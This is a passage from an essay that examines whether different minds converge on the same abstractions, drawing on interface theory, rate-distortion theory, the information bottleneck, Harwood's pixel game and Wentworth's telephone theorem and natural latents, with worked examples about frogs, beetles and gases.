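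The winning strategy, as Prakash and colleagues define it, uses the probabilities of all the possible states given the percept. In Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem, an ideal system with minimal memory has to store this same posterior. Prakash and colleagues explain that they described both strategies as inferences about the world so that the two could compete on equal terms. They still take the result to support their view that perception is not inference about an objective world. Their theorem can hardly show this, since the winning strategy makes such an inference.

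They could answer that a real creature might skip the inference and store only the averages, 5 for one sensation and 6.6 for the other. It would then choose just as well without representing any foods. But the averages are useful only while the foods keep the same values and the creature wants the foods for the same purpose.

### A second task

Suppose the frog also needs pools for laying eggs, and only levels 3 and 4 are deep enough. Each level now has two payoffs.

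| Water level | Worth for feeding | Worth for laying eggs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 |

No two rows are the same, so for any two levels the frog confuses, one is worth 10 and the other nothing in at least one task. In that task, the frog will sometimes choose the wrong pool. A percept that serves both tasks perfectly must therefore separate all four levels. The good/bad percept still earns 7.5 for feeding but only 5 for laying eggs, while the low/high percept earns 5 for feeding and 7.5 for laying eggs. If the tasks are equally frequent, each percept averages 6.25, and no other one-bit percept does better. Seeing all four levels earns 7.5 on both tasks, so the second bit now adds an average of 1.25 per choice.

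Arguing against Hoffman in 2015, Barton Anderson pointed out that an animal can face several tasks even when it has only one need. An animal whose salt level is wrong has to know whether to seek salt or avoid it, and it can't work that out from a percept that registers only "bad".

Hoffman and his colleague Manish Singh had themselves asked in 2012 whether perception would become more veridical if it had to serve many purposes. They saw no reason in principle why it should, but called the question open until someone had worked out mathematical models. In 2022, Marlene Berke and colleagues simulated creatures whose fixed perceptual systems had to serve many tasks, and found that the fittest had veridical perception. Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, traces this history and supplies a general proof.

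In Dalla Riva's model, a creature has one fixed map from states of the world to percepts and uses it for every task. Only its response to a percept may vary with the task. A task assigns a payoff f(w) to each state w, and some tasks are more frequent or more important than others. The distance between two states depends on how much their payoffs differ, averaged over the tasks:

σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

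For the frog's levels 1 and 2, the payoffs differ by 10 for feeding and by nothing for laying eggs, so σ² is (100 + 0)/2 = 50. For levels 1 and 3, whose payoffs differ on both tasks, σ² is 100. The tasks separate two states if σ² is greater than zero, which is called the separation condition. If σ² is zero, the two states have the same payoff on every task that matters, so confusing them does no harm.

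Dalla Riva scores a percept by how accurately a creature can estimate payoffs from it. His main theorem is that the average squared error of these estimates is zero if and only if the percept never merges two states that the creature's tasks separate. He calls such a percept ecologically veridical. It may still merge states that the tasks don't separate. If the tasks separate every pair of states, an ecologically veridical percept must be fully veridical, meaning it merges no states. Adding a task can increase the number of distinctions a creature needs but can never reduce it.

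If a creature has too few percepts to make all these distinctions, the best percept preserves the ones that matter most, given how often each task arises. If the frog has only one bit and nine of its ten choices are about food, the good/bad percept averages 7.25 and the low/high percept 5.25. If most of its choices are about eggs, the low/high percept does better. So two frogs at the same pools could do best with different percepts because they spend their time differently.

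### Whether evolution would get there

That theorem identifies the best percept without showing that evolution would produce it. Dalla Riva therefore adds a model of a population in which percepts are inherited, errors reduce the number of offspring, and mutations alter the map from states to percepts. Let R be the error of a creature's percept, T the number of tasks it faces in a generation and W̄ the population's average fitness. Selection by itself changes the average error in each generation by

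−T · Var(R)/W̄.

This is never positive, so selection reduces the average error as long as some creatures make larger errors than others. Mutation can counteract this reduction. In the long run, the population gathers around the best percept it can reach through a chain of viable mutations, which may not be the best percept possible.

Dalla Riva simulated 500 creatures with 11 states and 11 possible percepts, using six families of tasks. In the most favourable family, about 63 per cent of creatures ended up with fully veridical percepts, whereas a random map would be fully veridical about once in 7,000 tries. The next family reached about 17 per cent, and the other four were near zero. The results depended little on the number of tasks per generation and much more on the distance between the two states that the tasks separated least. When this distance was very small, selection was too weak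 to maintain the distinction against mutation.

The creatures in the unsuccessful families made errors about as small on average as those in the successful one. They confused only states whose payoffs were nearly equal. Good performance is therefore evidence of a model's accuracy only where mistakes would greatly reduce the creature's payoff.

This also qualifies the idea that many tasks are needed. Feeding alone doesn't separate levels 2 and 3 because their payoffs are exactly equal. If the payoffs were 0.1, 10, 9.9 and 0, feeding alone would separate all four levels, and Dalla Riva shows that a task with payoffs drawn at random from a continuous range almost certainly has no ties. But the frog would gain so little by telling level 2 from level 3 that selection might never preserve the distinction. A second task can help by making the difference between those levels matter more to the frog.

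The theorem has other limits. It assumes that selection acts on how well creatures estimate payoffs, whereas natural selection acts on what they do. A frog deciding whether to enter a pool may not need to distinguish a payoff of 9 from one of 10, but the theorem requires it to. The theorem also takes the tasks as given, although many animals alter their surroundings and so affect which tasks they face.

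The result depends mainly on assuming that the percept is fixed. If the frog could switch without penalty from a good/bad percept when hungry to a low/high percept when laying eggs, one bit at a time would be enough. Dalla Riva accepts that Hoffman's conclusion would then apply to each task separately, and that attention may let real animals switch like this to some extent. But the frog's eyes would have to be able to supply either distinction, so the animal as a whole would still have access to both, even if it never used them together.

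### Distinctions and structure

A percept can separate every state and still misrepresent how the states are related. The frog could perceive each pool as two bits, one for "good for feeding" and one for "good for eggs". Together the bits identify the level, but they don't show that the levels form a scale from shallow to deep. The tasks instead arrange the levels in a ring, so by the measure σ², levels 1 and 4, the driest and the deepest, are as close to each other as levels 1 and 2.

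Hoffman's side can therefore accept the theorem and keep part of its position. In 2020, Chetan Prakash, Hoffman and others proved that a single payoff function hardly ever preserves structures such as order when the world has many states. Dalla Riva argues that many tasks reverse this by restoring the structure they require. But the frog's tasks require only four distinctions, not the order of the levels.

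Martínez's *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* offers a family of counterexamples in which order does survive. One of Hoffman's favourite examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles, apparently because the glass is shiny and brown like a female's wing cases. Martínez points out that this beetle responds to one cue with one fixed action. Many simple animals are more flexible. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and bark colour together, and neither cue is enough alone.

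His model has a beetle choosing among three trees by smell. The smell ranges from 0 to 1, and the beetle's percept sorts it into four categories. The best value is 0.2 on dark-barked trees and 0.8 on light-barked ones, and the payoff falls off on both sides along a bell curve. Both kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle sees the bark's colour separately. The best percept divides the scale of smells into four consecutive ranges, preserving their order. The beetle then chooses the weakest smell when the bark is dark and the strongest when it is light, which earns 0.66. A percept that groups smells around both peaks earns 0.44, and one that follows only one of the peaks earns 0.40. In a world with a single peak, the interface percept earns 0.67 and the best order-preserving one earns 0.48.

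The order-preserving percept does better as long as the peaks are more than about one standard deviation of the bell curve apart. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's argument works only for creatures driven by a single cue. When a creature has to combine several pieces of information, the part that handles smell can't determine what a smell is worth, and does best by signalling how strong the smell is.

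But the comparison is not quite even, because the beetle with the order-preserving percept reverses its preferences when the bark changes colour, while the beetles with interface percepts apply one ranking of percepts in both contexts. This may explain part of the difference in payoff. In the frog example, where the frog can rank its percepts afresh for each task, the two one-bit percepts do equally well, though only one preserves order. Martínez's model shows that a percept tuned to payoffs can fail badly when the payoffs also depend on something else, but not that flexible creatures always need percepts that preserve order.

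He accepts Hoffman's assumption that payoffs usually rise and fall instead of increasing steadily. He also sees merit in the philosopher Cailin O'Connor's objection that it is unwarranted to assume that payoffs have little relation to the structure of the world. If she is right, percepts tuned to payoffs will preserve some of that structure even in creatures with simple responses.

### Changing environments

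Tasks can also vary over time because environments change, and Angelucci and colleagues use this as an argument against Hoffman. The frog example shows why it might matter. Suppose the insects move, so that levels 3 and 4 are now the best for feeding and level 2 is worth nothing. A frog with the good/bad percept still groups levels 2 and 3 together, but that category is now right only half the time, so the frog and its descendants will earn 5 until a new percept evolves. A frog that sees all four levels only has to learn which of them now contain food, and can return to 7.5 within its lifetime.

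Prakash and colleagues reply to objections of this kind that both strategies face the same payoffs at any given moment, so the proof applies at every moment. This correctly defends the theorem, which assumes that both creatures already know the current payoffs. But the fitness-only strategy can adjust when payoffs change because it can combine the new payoffs with the probabilities of the underlying states. A creature that had stored only an average payoff for each percept would have to learn new averages from scratch. The reply therefore works best for the version of the fitness-only strategy that contains a model of the world.

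Whether change favours accuracy depends on how often it happens. Between changes, the second bit doesn't help the frog and may put it at a disadvantage. If the insects moved only once in 100,000 generations, selection could eliminate the ability to see four levels long before it was needed, so the change might have no effect. If they moved every few years, frogs with that ability would keep recovering faster than the rest, so frequent change acts much like a wider range of tasks.

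### Beliefs

Alvin Plantinga raised the same worry about beliefs in his evolutionary argument against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He argued that natural selection affects beliefs only through behaviour, and that false beliefs can produce the right behaviour. For example, a man who wants to pet a tiger might believe that the way to do so is to run away from it. Plantinga concluded that if evolution without divine guidance gives us no reason to expect reliable beliefs, a naturalist has a reason to doubt all of her beliefs, including naturalism. The same answer applies here as to the interface theory. The man's belief saves him only because he has an odd desire, and it would lead him badly wrong if he also wanted to pet his dog or keep a tiger away from his children. False beliefs are therefore much less likely to produce the right behaviour when they have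 to work with many desires. But this answer covers only beliefs whose errors would affect what people do. Plantinga's worry is harder to dismiss for beliefs about metaphysics, because survival has rarely depended on getting them right.

### What premise 2 can claim

These results support premise 2 only for accuracy about the distinctions that the range of tasks requires. The pressure to preserve a distinction is proportional to the harm done by confusing the two states, and where that harm is negligible, the model may stay wrong indefinitely. The premise also assumes that the same model has to serve many tasks, or the same task under changing conditions. An animal with a single, unchanging task may do best with categories that would be useless for anything else.

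The models on both sides cannot settle Hoffman's wider claim that space and physical objects exist only in our interface. They are all built on a set of states with payoffs attached, and none can show what those states are really like.

The revised premise is weaker than the one McDougall needed, because it makes accuracy relative to the range of tasks a mind faces. In one of Dalla Riva's examples, a bat and a monkey live in the same forest canopy. They face different tasks, so they should preserve different distinctions, each animal being accurate about what matters to it. They will share a distinction, such as that between a branch and a gap, if both would be worse off for missing it. A difference that shows up only in echoes may be vital to the bat but irrelevant to anything the monkey does.

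## Why limited resources force abstraction, and what they leave open

According to Premise 2, effective action requires high-level models when resources are limited. That condition is essential because the enormous table of right actions described earlier performs perfectly without summarising anything. Only a system that lacks the resources for such a table has a reason to abstract. But many different summaries may fit within the same limits, so limited resources could force every mind to abstract without leading any two of them to the same abstractions.

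### A system with nothing to save

Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, argue that abstraction results from a limit on how much information a decision-maker can process. In their model, the decision-maker observes its situation and chooses an action, with a penalty for every bit of information about the situation that it uses. With no penalty, it can tailor its action to each situation, and as the penalty rises, it treats more situations alike.

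One of their examples has the same payoffs as this choice of clothes for a walk. Rain and sun are equally likely. A raincoat is worth 1 in rain and nothing in sun, a T-shirt is worth 1 in sun and nothing in rain, and a light jacket is worth 0.7 in either. Someone who can check the weather without penalty never wears the jacket and averages 1. Someone who can't check should always wear it, because guessing between the other two averages only 0.5. If each bit of information carries a moderate penalty, the best policy is a hurried look at the sky, which sometimes leads to the wrong choice. Once the penalty exceeds about 0.38 per bit, it is better to wear the jacket and ignore the sky.

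A decision-maker may also ignore information because it makes no difference. In another of Genewein and Braun's examples, the tasks are to colour squares on a 3-by-3 grid. One task rewards any pattern with exactly four coloured squares, of which there are 126. Another rewards colouring as many squares as possible while leaving at least one row and one column white. Nine patterns do this best, and all of them have four coloured squares. If using information is penalised even slightly, the decision-maker uses those nine patterns for both tasks. It then performs just as well on both without needing to know which one it faces.

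*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that every physical system must use resources to compute, which makes the pressure to compress information almost universal.

### What information costs an animal

The energy that cells use to transmit information is easiest to measure in the eyes of flies, where researchers can record from single light-sensitive cells. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) compared the same type of cell in four species. They showed each cell a flickering light, worked out from its voltage how much information it transmitted, and estimated how much ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, it used. In bright light, a blowfly's cell transmitted about 955 bits and used about 7 billion ATP molecules per second, or roughly 7 million molecules per bit.

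Energy use rises faster than capacity. The best cells transmitted about five times as much information as a fruit fly's but used about 25 times as much energy. Across the four species, energy use rose roughly as the 1.7th power of the maximum rate, so doubling the rate would more than triple energy use. Four species are too few to establish the exact exponent.

Unused capacity also takes energy to maintain. In complete darkness, the cells still used about a fifth as much energy as in bright light. For a blowfly, this comes to about 2 per cent of its resting metabolism. Niven and colleagues conclude that evolution should reduce these cells' performance to the minimum that the fly's behaviour requires. In male blowflies, for instance, the cells that face forward transmit more information than those that face sideways or backwards.

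These measurements count bits regardless of what they represent. Niven and colleagues justify this by arguing that the cells supply many different circuits and don't seem to be specialised for particular features. A bit about an approaching bird therefore uses as much energy as a bit about a fluttering leaf. Saving energy is a reason for the fly to transmit less information, but not a reason to keep information about the bird rather than the leaf.

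### Rate-distortion theory

Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with compression that loses detail, separates the two matters. Let X be the state of the world and M what the system stores about it. A code p(m|x) gives the probability of storing m when the state is x. The distortion d(x,m) is the harm done by relying on m when the state is really x. The theory asks for the smallest amount of information that keeps the average distortion E[d] down to some limit D:

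R(D) = min I(X;M), over all codes p(m|x) with E[d(x,m)] ≤ D

The mutual information I(X;M) = H(X) − H(X|M) is the uncertainty about the state before the system consults its memory minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The rate R(D) is measured in bits per observation. In general, R(D) is a limit that codes approach by encoding many observations together.

The frog from the previous section is a simple example. Identifying which of four equally likely water levels a pool has takes 2 bits, but to feed, the frog only has to tell good pools (levels 2 and 3) from bad ones. Suppose that mistaking a good pool for a bad one, or the reverse, does 10 units of harm, and other mistakes do none. The frog can then avoid all harm with 1 bit. If it can tolerate a mistake about one pool in ten, so that D is 1, it needs only 0.53 bits.

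For laying eggs, levels 3 and 4 are the good ones. Two of the four levels are again good, so the calculation gives the same rates as for feeding, 1 bit for no mistakes and 0.53 bits for one in ten. But the feeding code groups level 3 with level 2, while the egg-laying code groups it with level 4. This difference comes from d, which depends on the task and determines what the bits are used for.

According to *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, a study of colour names, a modeller using the theory must first specify a set of possible states, the frequency of each state, and a penalty for misrepresenting it in some task. The environment determines the frequencies. It also affects the penalties, since deep water can drown a frog whatever its goals, but the penalties depend on what the creature is going to do as well. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) describe the difficulty of choosing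 a distortion function, which assigns these penalties, in *The information bottleneck method*: "an arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection."

Even after someone has chosen d, the theory yields a range of best codes, one for each level of tolerated harm. *Optimal forgetting*, which applies the theory to human memory, emphasises that no single encoding is optimal. Two frogs with the same task but different resource limits may therefore use different codes. A system with fewer resources doesn't always behave like a blurred version of one with more. For example, a walker who can't check the weather always wears the jacket, which a walker who can check freely never wears.

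### The information bottleneck

Tishby and his co-authors proposed a way to do without a distortion function. In their method, the information bottleneck, one names a second variable Y that the system needs to know about, and looks for the code that minimises

I(M;X) − β I(M;Y).

The first term is the information the system stores about X, and the second is the information its memory provides about Y. The number β sets how many extra stored bits are acceptable for one more bit about Y. If β is zero, the best code stores nothing, and as β grows, the system stores more detail. This resembles McDougall's f(X), except that with the bottleneck, a system can also drop some of the information that reaches Y if storing it would take too many bits.

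A measure of distortion then follows from the mathematics. The harm in storing m when the state is x turns out to be

d(x,m) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / p(y|m)],

where the sum is over the values of Y. This is zero if m supports exactly the same predictions about Y as x does, and it grows as the predictions diverge. Two states that have the same implications for Y can share a code at no cost.

The choice of Y now determines which information the best code preserves, as the choice of d did before. In one of Tishby and colleagues' examples, the input is a sound recording, and Y might be the words spoken or the speaker's identity. Suppose there are four equally likely recordings, of Anna and Ben each saying "yes" and "no". If Y is the word, the best one-bit code groups the two recordings of "yes" together and the two of "no" together. If Y is the speaker, it groups Anna's two recordings together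 and Ben's two together. Each code preserves all the information about its own variable and none about the other.

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that there is a neutral choice of Y. Wentworth's definition in effect takes Y to be everything far from X, without reference to anyone's goals. Marzen and DeDeo (2017), in *The evolution of lossy compression*, mention other researchers' similar approach, which penalises a percept for failing to predict future states of the environment.

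A neutral choice seems adequate for a system that can store everything relevant to Y. A system with less room has to drop something, and bits are a poor guide to importance. Suppose a rabbit can store one bit about its meadow. The grass leans left or right with equal probability, so its direction carries one bit. A hawk is overhead one time in a thousand, and knowing whether it is there provides only 0.011 bits on average, because the hawk is nearly always absent. The rabbit would predict more about the meadow by keeping track of the grass, but it would live longer by keeping track of the hawk.

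### The evolution of lossy compression

Marzen and DeDeo use rate-distortion theory to ask how much information an animal needs as its environment becomes more complicated. Their environment has N equally likely states. Mistaking one state for another incurs a randomly drawn penalty, and getting the state right incurs none. An animal's fitness is higher when D + r/β is lower, where D is the average penalty, r is the number of bits the animal takes in, and β is now the efficiency with which it processes them.

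The result depends on d_min, the smallest penalty for any confusion. If the animal tolerates an average penalty above d_min, the information it needs levels off as the number of states, N, grows, so a billion states require about as many bits as a million. This happens because the number of states that can be harmlessly confused with any given one grows as fast as N. Suppose the penalties follow an exponential distribution, in which small penalties are common and d_min is effectively zero, and the animal tolerates 1 per cent of the average penalty. About one in a hundred of the other states can then stand in for any given state, so roughly a hundred categories, which take at most 6.6 bits, are enough however many states there are. Tolerating only 0.1 per cent takes at most 10 bits. The animals in the simulations needed considerably less than these limits.

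If the animal insists on an average penalty below d_min, it can't rely on harmless confusions. For large N, the rate then lies between two limits that both grow with N:

(1 − D/d_min) log₂N ≤ R(D) ≤ (1 − D/d̄) log₂N

where d̄ is the average penalty for a confusion. For an animal that tolerates half of d_min, the lower limit rises by one bit every time the number of states quadruples.

Marzen and DeDeo infer that evolution should bring animals close to the boundary. More efficient nerves let an animal reduce its errors, but once D falls below d_min, the animal needs more resources to stay that accurate each time its environment becomes more complex. Animals should therefore end up barely able to make the least important distinctions. One testable consequence is that a harmless species that mimics a poisonous one should resemble it about as closely as two poisonous species resemble each other,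 because predators have little reason to tell the poisonous ones apart.

States that vary continuously may not have this boundary. For example, if the state is a single normally distributed quantity and the penalty is the squared error, the required information always grows with the range of the quantity. *Information theory, predictability and the emergence of complex life* treats replication and natural selection directly, and points out that they are less explicit in Marzen and DeDeo's model. Marzen and DeDeo instead calculate the best code and argue that simple hill-climbing would find it.

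Their most important finding for convergence is that when N is large, almost any two random sets of penalties give nearly the same R(D), and so require about the same amount of information, although the best codes differ greatly in content. The two sets could belong to two species that live among the same states but have unrelated needs. The species would need sensory systems of almost equal size and would sort the states into about the same number of categories, but the categories themselves would have little in common.

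Real penalties have structure, however, and Marzen and DeDeo expect many of them to form blocks. Confusing an eagle with a leopard may do little harm to an animal that both hunt, while confusing either with food could be fatal. An efficient code for such an animal would separate predators sharply from prey and make finer divisions within each group. Species whose penalties form the same blocks should share these main divisions, even if their finer ones differ. The agreement would come from their similar needs, and efficiency would only keep them from wasting resources on other distinctions.

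### The pixel game

The pixel game in Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* illustrates the same point with a system small enough to describe completely. The board has six rows of six squares, each randomly set to black or white at the start. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps, the player scores one point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half, so a perfect score is 36.

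A lookup table can play perfectly. It has two rules for each square, one for finding it white and one for finding it black. For the top-left square, the rules are to flip it and move on if it is white, and just to move on if it is black. With 36 squares, this makes 72 rules. A shorter program needs only four:

- In the top half, if the square is white, flip it and move on.
- In the top half, if the square is black, move on.
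- In the bottom half, if the square is black, flip it and move on.
- In the bottom half, if the square is white, move on.

The program also has to define the halves, but this takes one comparison, since a square is in the top half if its row number is 3 or less. Both programs score 36. Harwood expects that training with a heavy penalty for long programs would produce something like the four rules, and that training without one could produce the table. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is plausible because nothing in the score favours the shorter program.

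Even the table leaves out most of what the player sees. The 72 rules ignore every square except the one under the cursor. A table with a separate entry for every possible board and cursor position would need about 2.5 trillion entries, so a system would need vast resources to play this tiny game without any abstraction.

A second player has the same board and is under the same pressure as the first, but its scoring is different. It gets a point for every black square in the central 4-by-4 block and every white square on the rim. It can also replace 72 rules with four, using "centre" and "rim" where the first program used "top half" and "bottom half". Its definition is slightly longer because it has to check that the row and the column are both between 2 and 5, though the length of each definition depends partly on the programming language. Otherwise it saves as much as the first player.

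The two sets of categories are statistically independent. Each half contains 8 central squares and 10 rim squares, so knowing which half a square is in doesn't help in guessing whether it is on the rim. If the second player could distinguish only top from bottom, its best score would be 20, from turning the whole board white. If the first player could distinguish only centre from rim, it would score 18 whichever colour it chose for each region.

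A commenter on Harwood's post objected that none of these regions is really in the environment, because they come from the scoring rules. This is the game's main limitation as a guide to the real world. The starting colours are random and no square affects any other, so nothing about the board favours one grouping of squares over another. If flipping one square in the top half changed the whole half, both players would have a use for the halves. The same commenter suggested that sharing a board could also produce agreement, because each player would need to learn the other's categories to predict its moves.

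Wentworth replied to Harwood that a system can reason correctly without natural abstractions, but has to use them to reason correctly with few resources. In the pixel game, each player's categories let that player reason correctly with few resources but are of no use to the other player.

### Which resource is scarce

These models limit either the number of bits or the number of rules. Real systems can also be short of time, energy or data, and each shortage can favour a different summary even when the task is the same. Suppose a harbour pilot has to say whether the water will be deep enough for a ship at a given hour.

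If the pilot has little memory but plenty of time, the best option is to store the size and timing of a few regular cycles in the tide and calculate the depth when someone asks. This summary is compact and covers any date, but it takes a lot of work to use. A printed table of the safe hours for the whole year is better if the pilot has plenty of memory but must answer at once, though it takes up far more space and doesn't describe the cycles that produced it. A measure such as R(D) doesn't capture this difference, because it counts the bits and not the work needed to use them. Marzen and DeDeo acknowledge that their model leaves out the work of processing.

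Limited energy may favour yet another summary. Suppose the pilot uses a battery-powered depth gauge that reports by radio. If transmission uses most of the power, the gauge should send a signal only when the depth crosses the level at which ships run aground. It then reports only whether the depth is safe or unsafe, although it may have to calculate a lot to decide when to transmit. Brains may face a similar trade-off. The comparison in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) suggests that a brain could save energy by sending less and computing more locally.

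Finally, the pilot may be short of data. Three days of readings aren't enough to separate the moon's main tidal cycle from the sun's, because the two are so close in length that telling them apart takes about a fortnight. A detailed model fitted to those readings would mostly fit accidents of the weather. Even with unlimited memory and time, the pilot would do better with the rough rule that high water comes about fifty minutes later each day. Genewein and Braun likewise count small samples and noisy signals among the limits that lead to abstraction.

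*Information-Theoretic Abstractions for Planning in Agents with Computational Constraints* (Larsson, Maity and Tsiotras, 2020) describes a way for a robot to plan routes using a simplified map that depends on its available computing resources. A related paper, *Q-Search Trees* (2019), notes that agents with limited resources may represent their environment differently from agents without such limits. Two robots with the same destination in the same building could therefore plan with different maps because one has a faster processor.

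We can therefore use efficiency to identify a particular abstraction only if we know what the system has to do and which resources it is short of. Yet some summaries are so much shorter than the full description that differences in tasks and resources may hardly matter. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of an apple, whose exact description would involve about 10²⁵ numbers. Treating it as a single object reduces this to a handful, such as its position and momentum. These are enough for catching, throwing or avoiding the apple, and almost any limit on resources would favour them over a description of the atoms. How far efficiency leads to shared abstractions thus depends on how many tasks the same few numbers can serve, and that depends partly on the environment.

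## Whether the environment alone decides which abstractions are good

A handful of numbers describes an apple well enough for many tasks. Premise 3 implies that the apple is typical, and that the environment determines which few quantities any mind would do well to track, whatever its senses and aims. Wentworth expects this for a physical reason, which generalises the example of the mouse and the cat. Noise wipes out most detail before it affects anything far away, so the few quantities that survive are the ones that matter for most predictions.

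### Information at a distance

*Natural Abstractions* explains why so little survives. Things mostly interact with their immediate neighbours, so an effect on something distant has to pass through many layers. At each layer, influences that nobody is tracking interfere with it. Chaos makes small disturbances grow quickly, so the distance need not be great. Anything that gets through must have passed every layer almost unchanged, so every layer contains a copy of it.

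Wentworth's definition makes the summary f(X) exact. If X is the complete state of some part of the world, f(X) must satisfy

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)) for every Y far away from X.

The rest of X then doesn't help someone who knows f(X) predict anything distant. The complete state also meets this condition, so we look for the smallest function that does. The condition doesn't favor any particular goal, so it might support premise 3.

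The Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of slides by Wentworth, uses a gas as an example. A one-litre flask of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete description needs six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. But someone who wants to know whether the stopper will fly out needs only the pressure P, the volume V and the temperature T. Even these are not independent, because

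PV = nRT,

where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. If you know how much gas is in a sealed flask, any two of the three quantities determine the third. Warming the flask from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by a tenth, wherever the individual molecules happened to be.

Collisions make the other details useless. An air molecule collides several billion times a second, and each collision multiplies a small error in its direction by roughly a hundred. After ten collisions, or about two billionths of a second, the error is about 10²⁰ times as large.

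Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has criticised Wentworth's mathematics, finds the underlying idea attractive and illustrates it with a thought experiment. Suppose you number the molecules and try to predict the velocity of number 57 after a long time. You could calculate it if you had almost perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enormous computing power. With less of either, you can only give a spread of likely velocities, which depends on the average energy per molecule. A somewhat cleverer observer does no better, because no other quantity would improve the prediction. So a human and a far more intelligent being would both have to use energy, or something equivalent to it.

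But a gas in equilibrium is about the best case there is. Soares calls it a "wild hope" that concepts such as trees and windows resemble energy in this respect. In a numerical example from Wentworth's slides, a single combination of variables accounts for nearly all of the connection between parts of a system. Of the separate ways in which the parts vary together, the strongest has a value of about 598,000, the next 121 and the third 0.19. This is encouraging, but the example was chosen to illustrate a definition, so it can't show how common such systems are in the world.

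### The telephone theorem

In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth argues that in the long run, information is either perfectly preserved or completely lost. He compares the world to the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is "yes" or "no", and each player has a 1 per cent chance of passing on the opposite of what they heard. After 10 players, the message is still right 91 per cent of the time. After 100, it is right 57 per cent of the time, and after 500 it is no better than a guess. If the players never make mistakes, the message survives however long the line is.

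The theorem extends this to any chain of variables M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …, in which each variable affects later ones only through the next. For a hot toaster, the variables might be successive layers of the surrounding air. The information that Mₙ contains about M₀ can decrease along the chain but never increase. It also can't fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. From then on, whatever remains passes from layer to layer without loss. This is possible only if there is some quantity that one can calculate from either of two neighbouring layers with the same result:

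fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint. If the layers are the states of a gas at successive moments in a sealed, insulated box, the energy of the gas is such a quantity.

The theorem describes only the infinite limit, but Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner point out that the abstractions people care about exist at finite distances. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would destroy information about it long before it reached another galaxy. Information about almost everything we have a word for is like the tenth player's message, degraded but still useful, and the theorem doesn't describe how such information behaves.

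This matters for premise 3 because someone has to decide what distance counts as far away. Molecules striking a bacterium from different sides push it about at random, so the pressure and temperature of the surrounding water leave out events that affect the bacterium. A person in the same water can ignore these collisions, so the two would need different summaries of the water even if physics alone determined the best summary at each scale.

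The theorem also does not show that the surviving information is small. Wentworth once wrote that this part of his hypothesis was "basically proven", but he agreed that he had claimed too much after Lang and his co-authors objected. Information can survive without being small, as in Wentworth's own example of the DNA that similar trees share. Every tree has copies of it, so it survives the loss of any one tree, but the sequence is far too long for anyone to remember. Wentworth had also hoped to prove that the details left over after summarising a system follow a simple family of probability distributions. That proof failed, and he told Lang and his co-authors that there was an 80 per cent chance that the statement itself was wrong.

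Another of Wentworth's definitions doesn't need layers. It treats an abstraction as information that is repeated in many parts of a system. One can estimate a gear's speed from any small patch of its metal, by averaging the velocities of the atoms there and allowing for the patch's distance from the axle, but one can't work out a single atom's velocity from a distant patch. To isolate the repeated information, Wentworth imagined erasing one variable at a time and redrawing it at random, given the values of all the others. Any information that remains after endless redrawing must have been present in more than one place.

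Soares questioned Wentworth about a theorem on this kind of redundancy and found that it works only for infinitely many variables. He objected that it therefore doesn't apply to windows, because there are finitely many of them. For example, a room might have ten slightly inaccurate thermometers. If you erase one reading and redraw it from the other nine, the new reading will be close to the old one but not identical. After enough repetitions, the ten readings will have drifted so far that they contain no information about the original temperature, although any one of them was a good guide to it at the start. Soares thought the theorem might be fixable, but that Wentworth had drawn stronger conclusions from it than it supported. Wentworth later agreed that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite cases.

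### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, answer part of this criticism with theorems that apply to as few as two variables and allow for error. A latent variable is something a mind uses to explain what it observes without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that can be observed and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

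- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ is no help in predicting X₂.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two lottery tickets for the same draw, each showing the date of the draw and six random numbers. The date is a natural latent because you can read it from either ticket, and once you know it, the numbers on one ticket don't help you guess anything on the other. The year is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the tickets also have the day and month in common. The entire contents of the first ticket mediate, but you can't work them out from the second.

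Wentworth and Lorell use the temperature of a gas in equilibrium as a physical example. Any large enough chunk of the gas gives almost the same temperature estimate, and chaos makes the remaining details of well-separated chunks nearly independent.

Their central theorem is that any latent variable that mediates between the observables determines any latent variable that is redundant across them. Suppose there are two observables. Anything that can be worked out from each of them separately is information they share, and a mediator must contain all the information they share, or they would still be correlated given the mediator. A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant, so it is the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant variable. If two minds each have a natural latent for the same two observables, each latent determines the other.

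To show how the theorem handles error, Wentworth and Lorell imagine someone who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was in the majority, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Before flipping, she considers every bias equally likely. The two majorities will nearly always agree unless the coin is almost fair, so the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first majority. The theorem then guarantees, without requiring infinitely many flips, that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

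### Translating one mind's concepts into another's

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions but have completely different internal structures. If so, two minds could agree about everything they observe without sharing any concepts. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one of the minds can rule this out.

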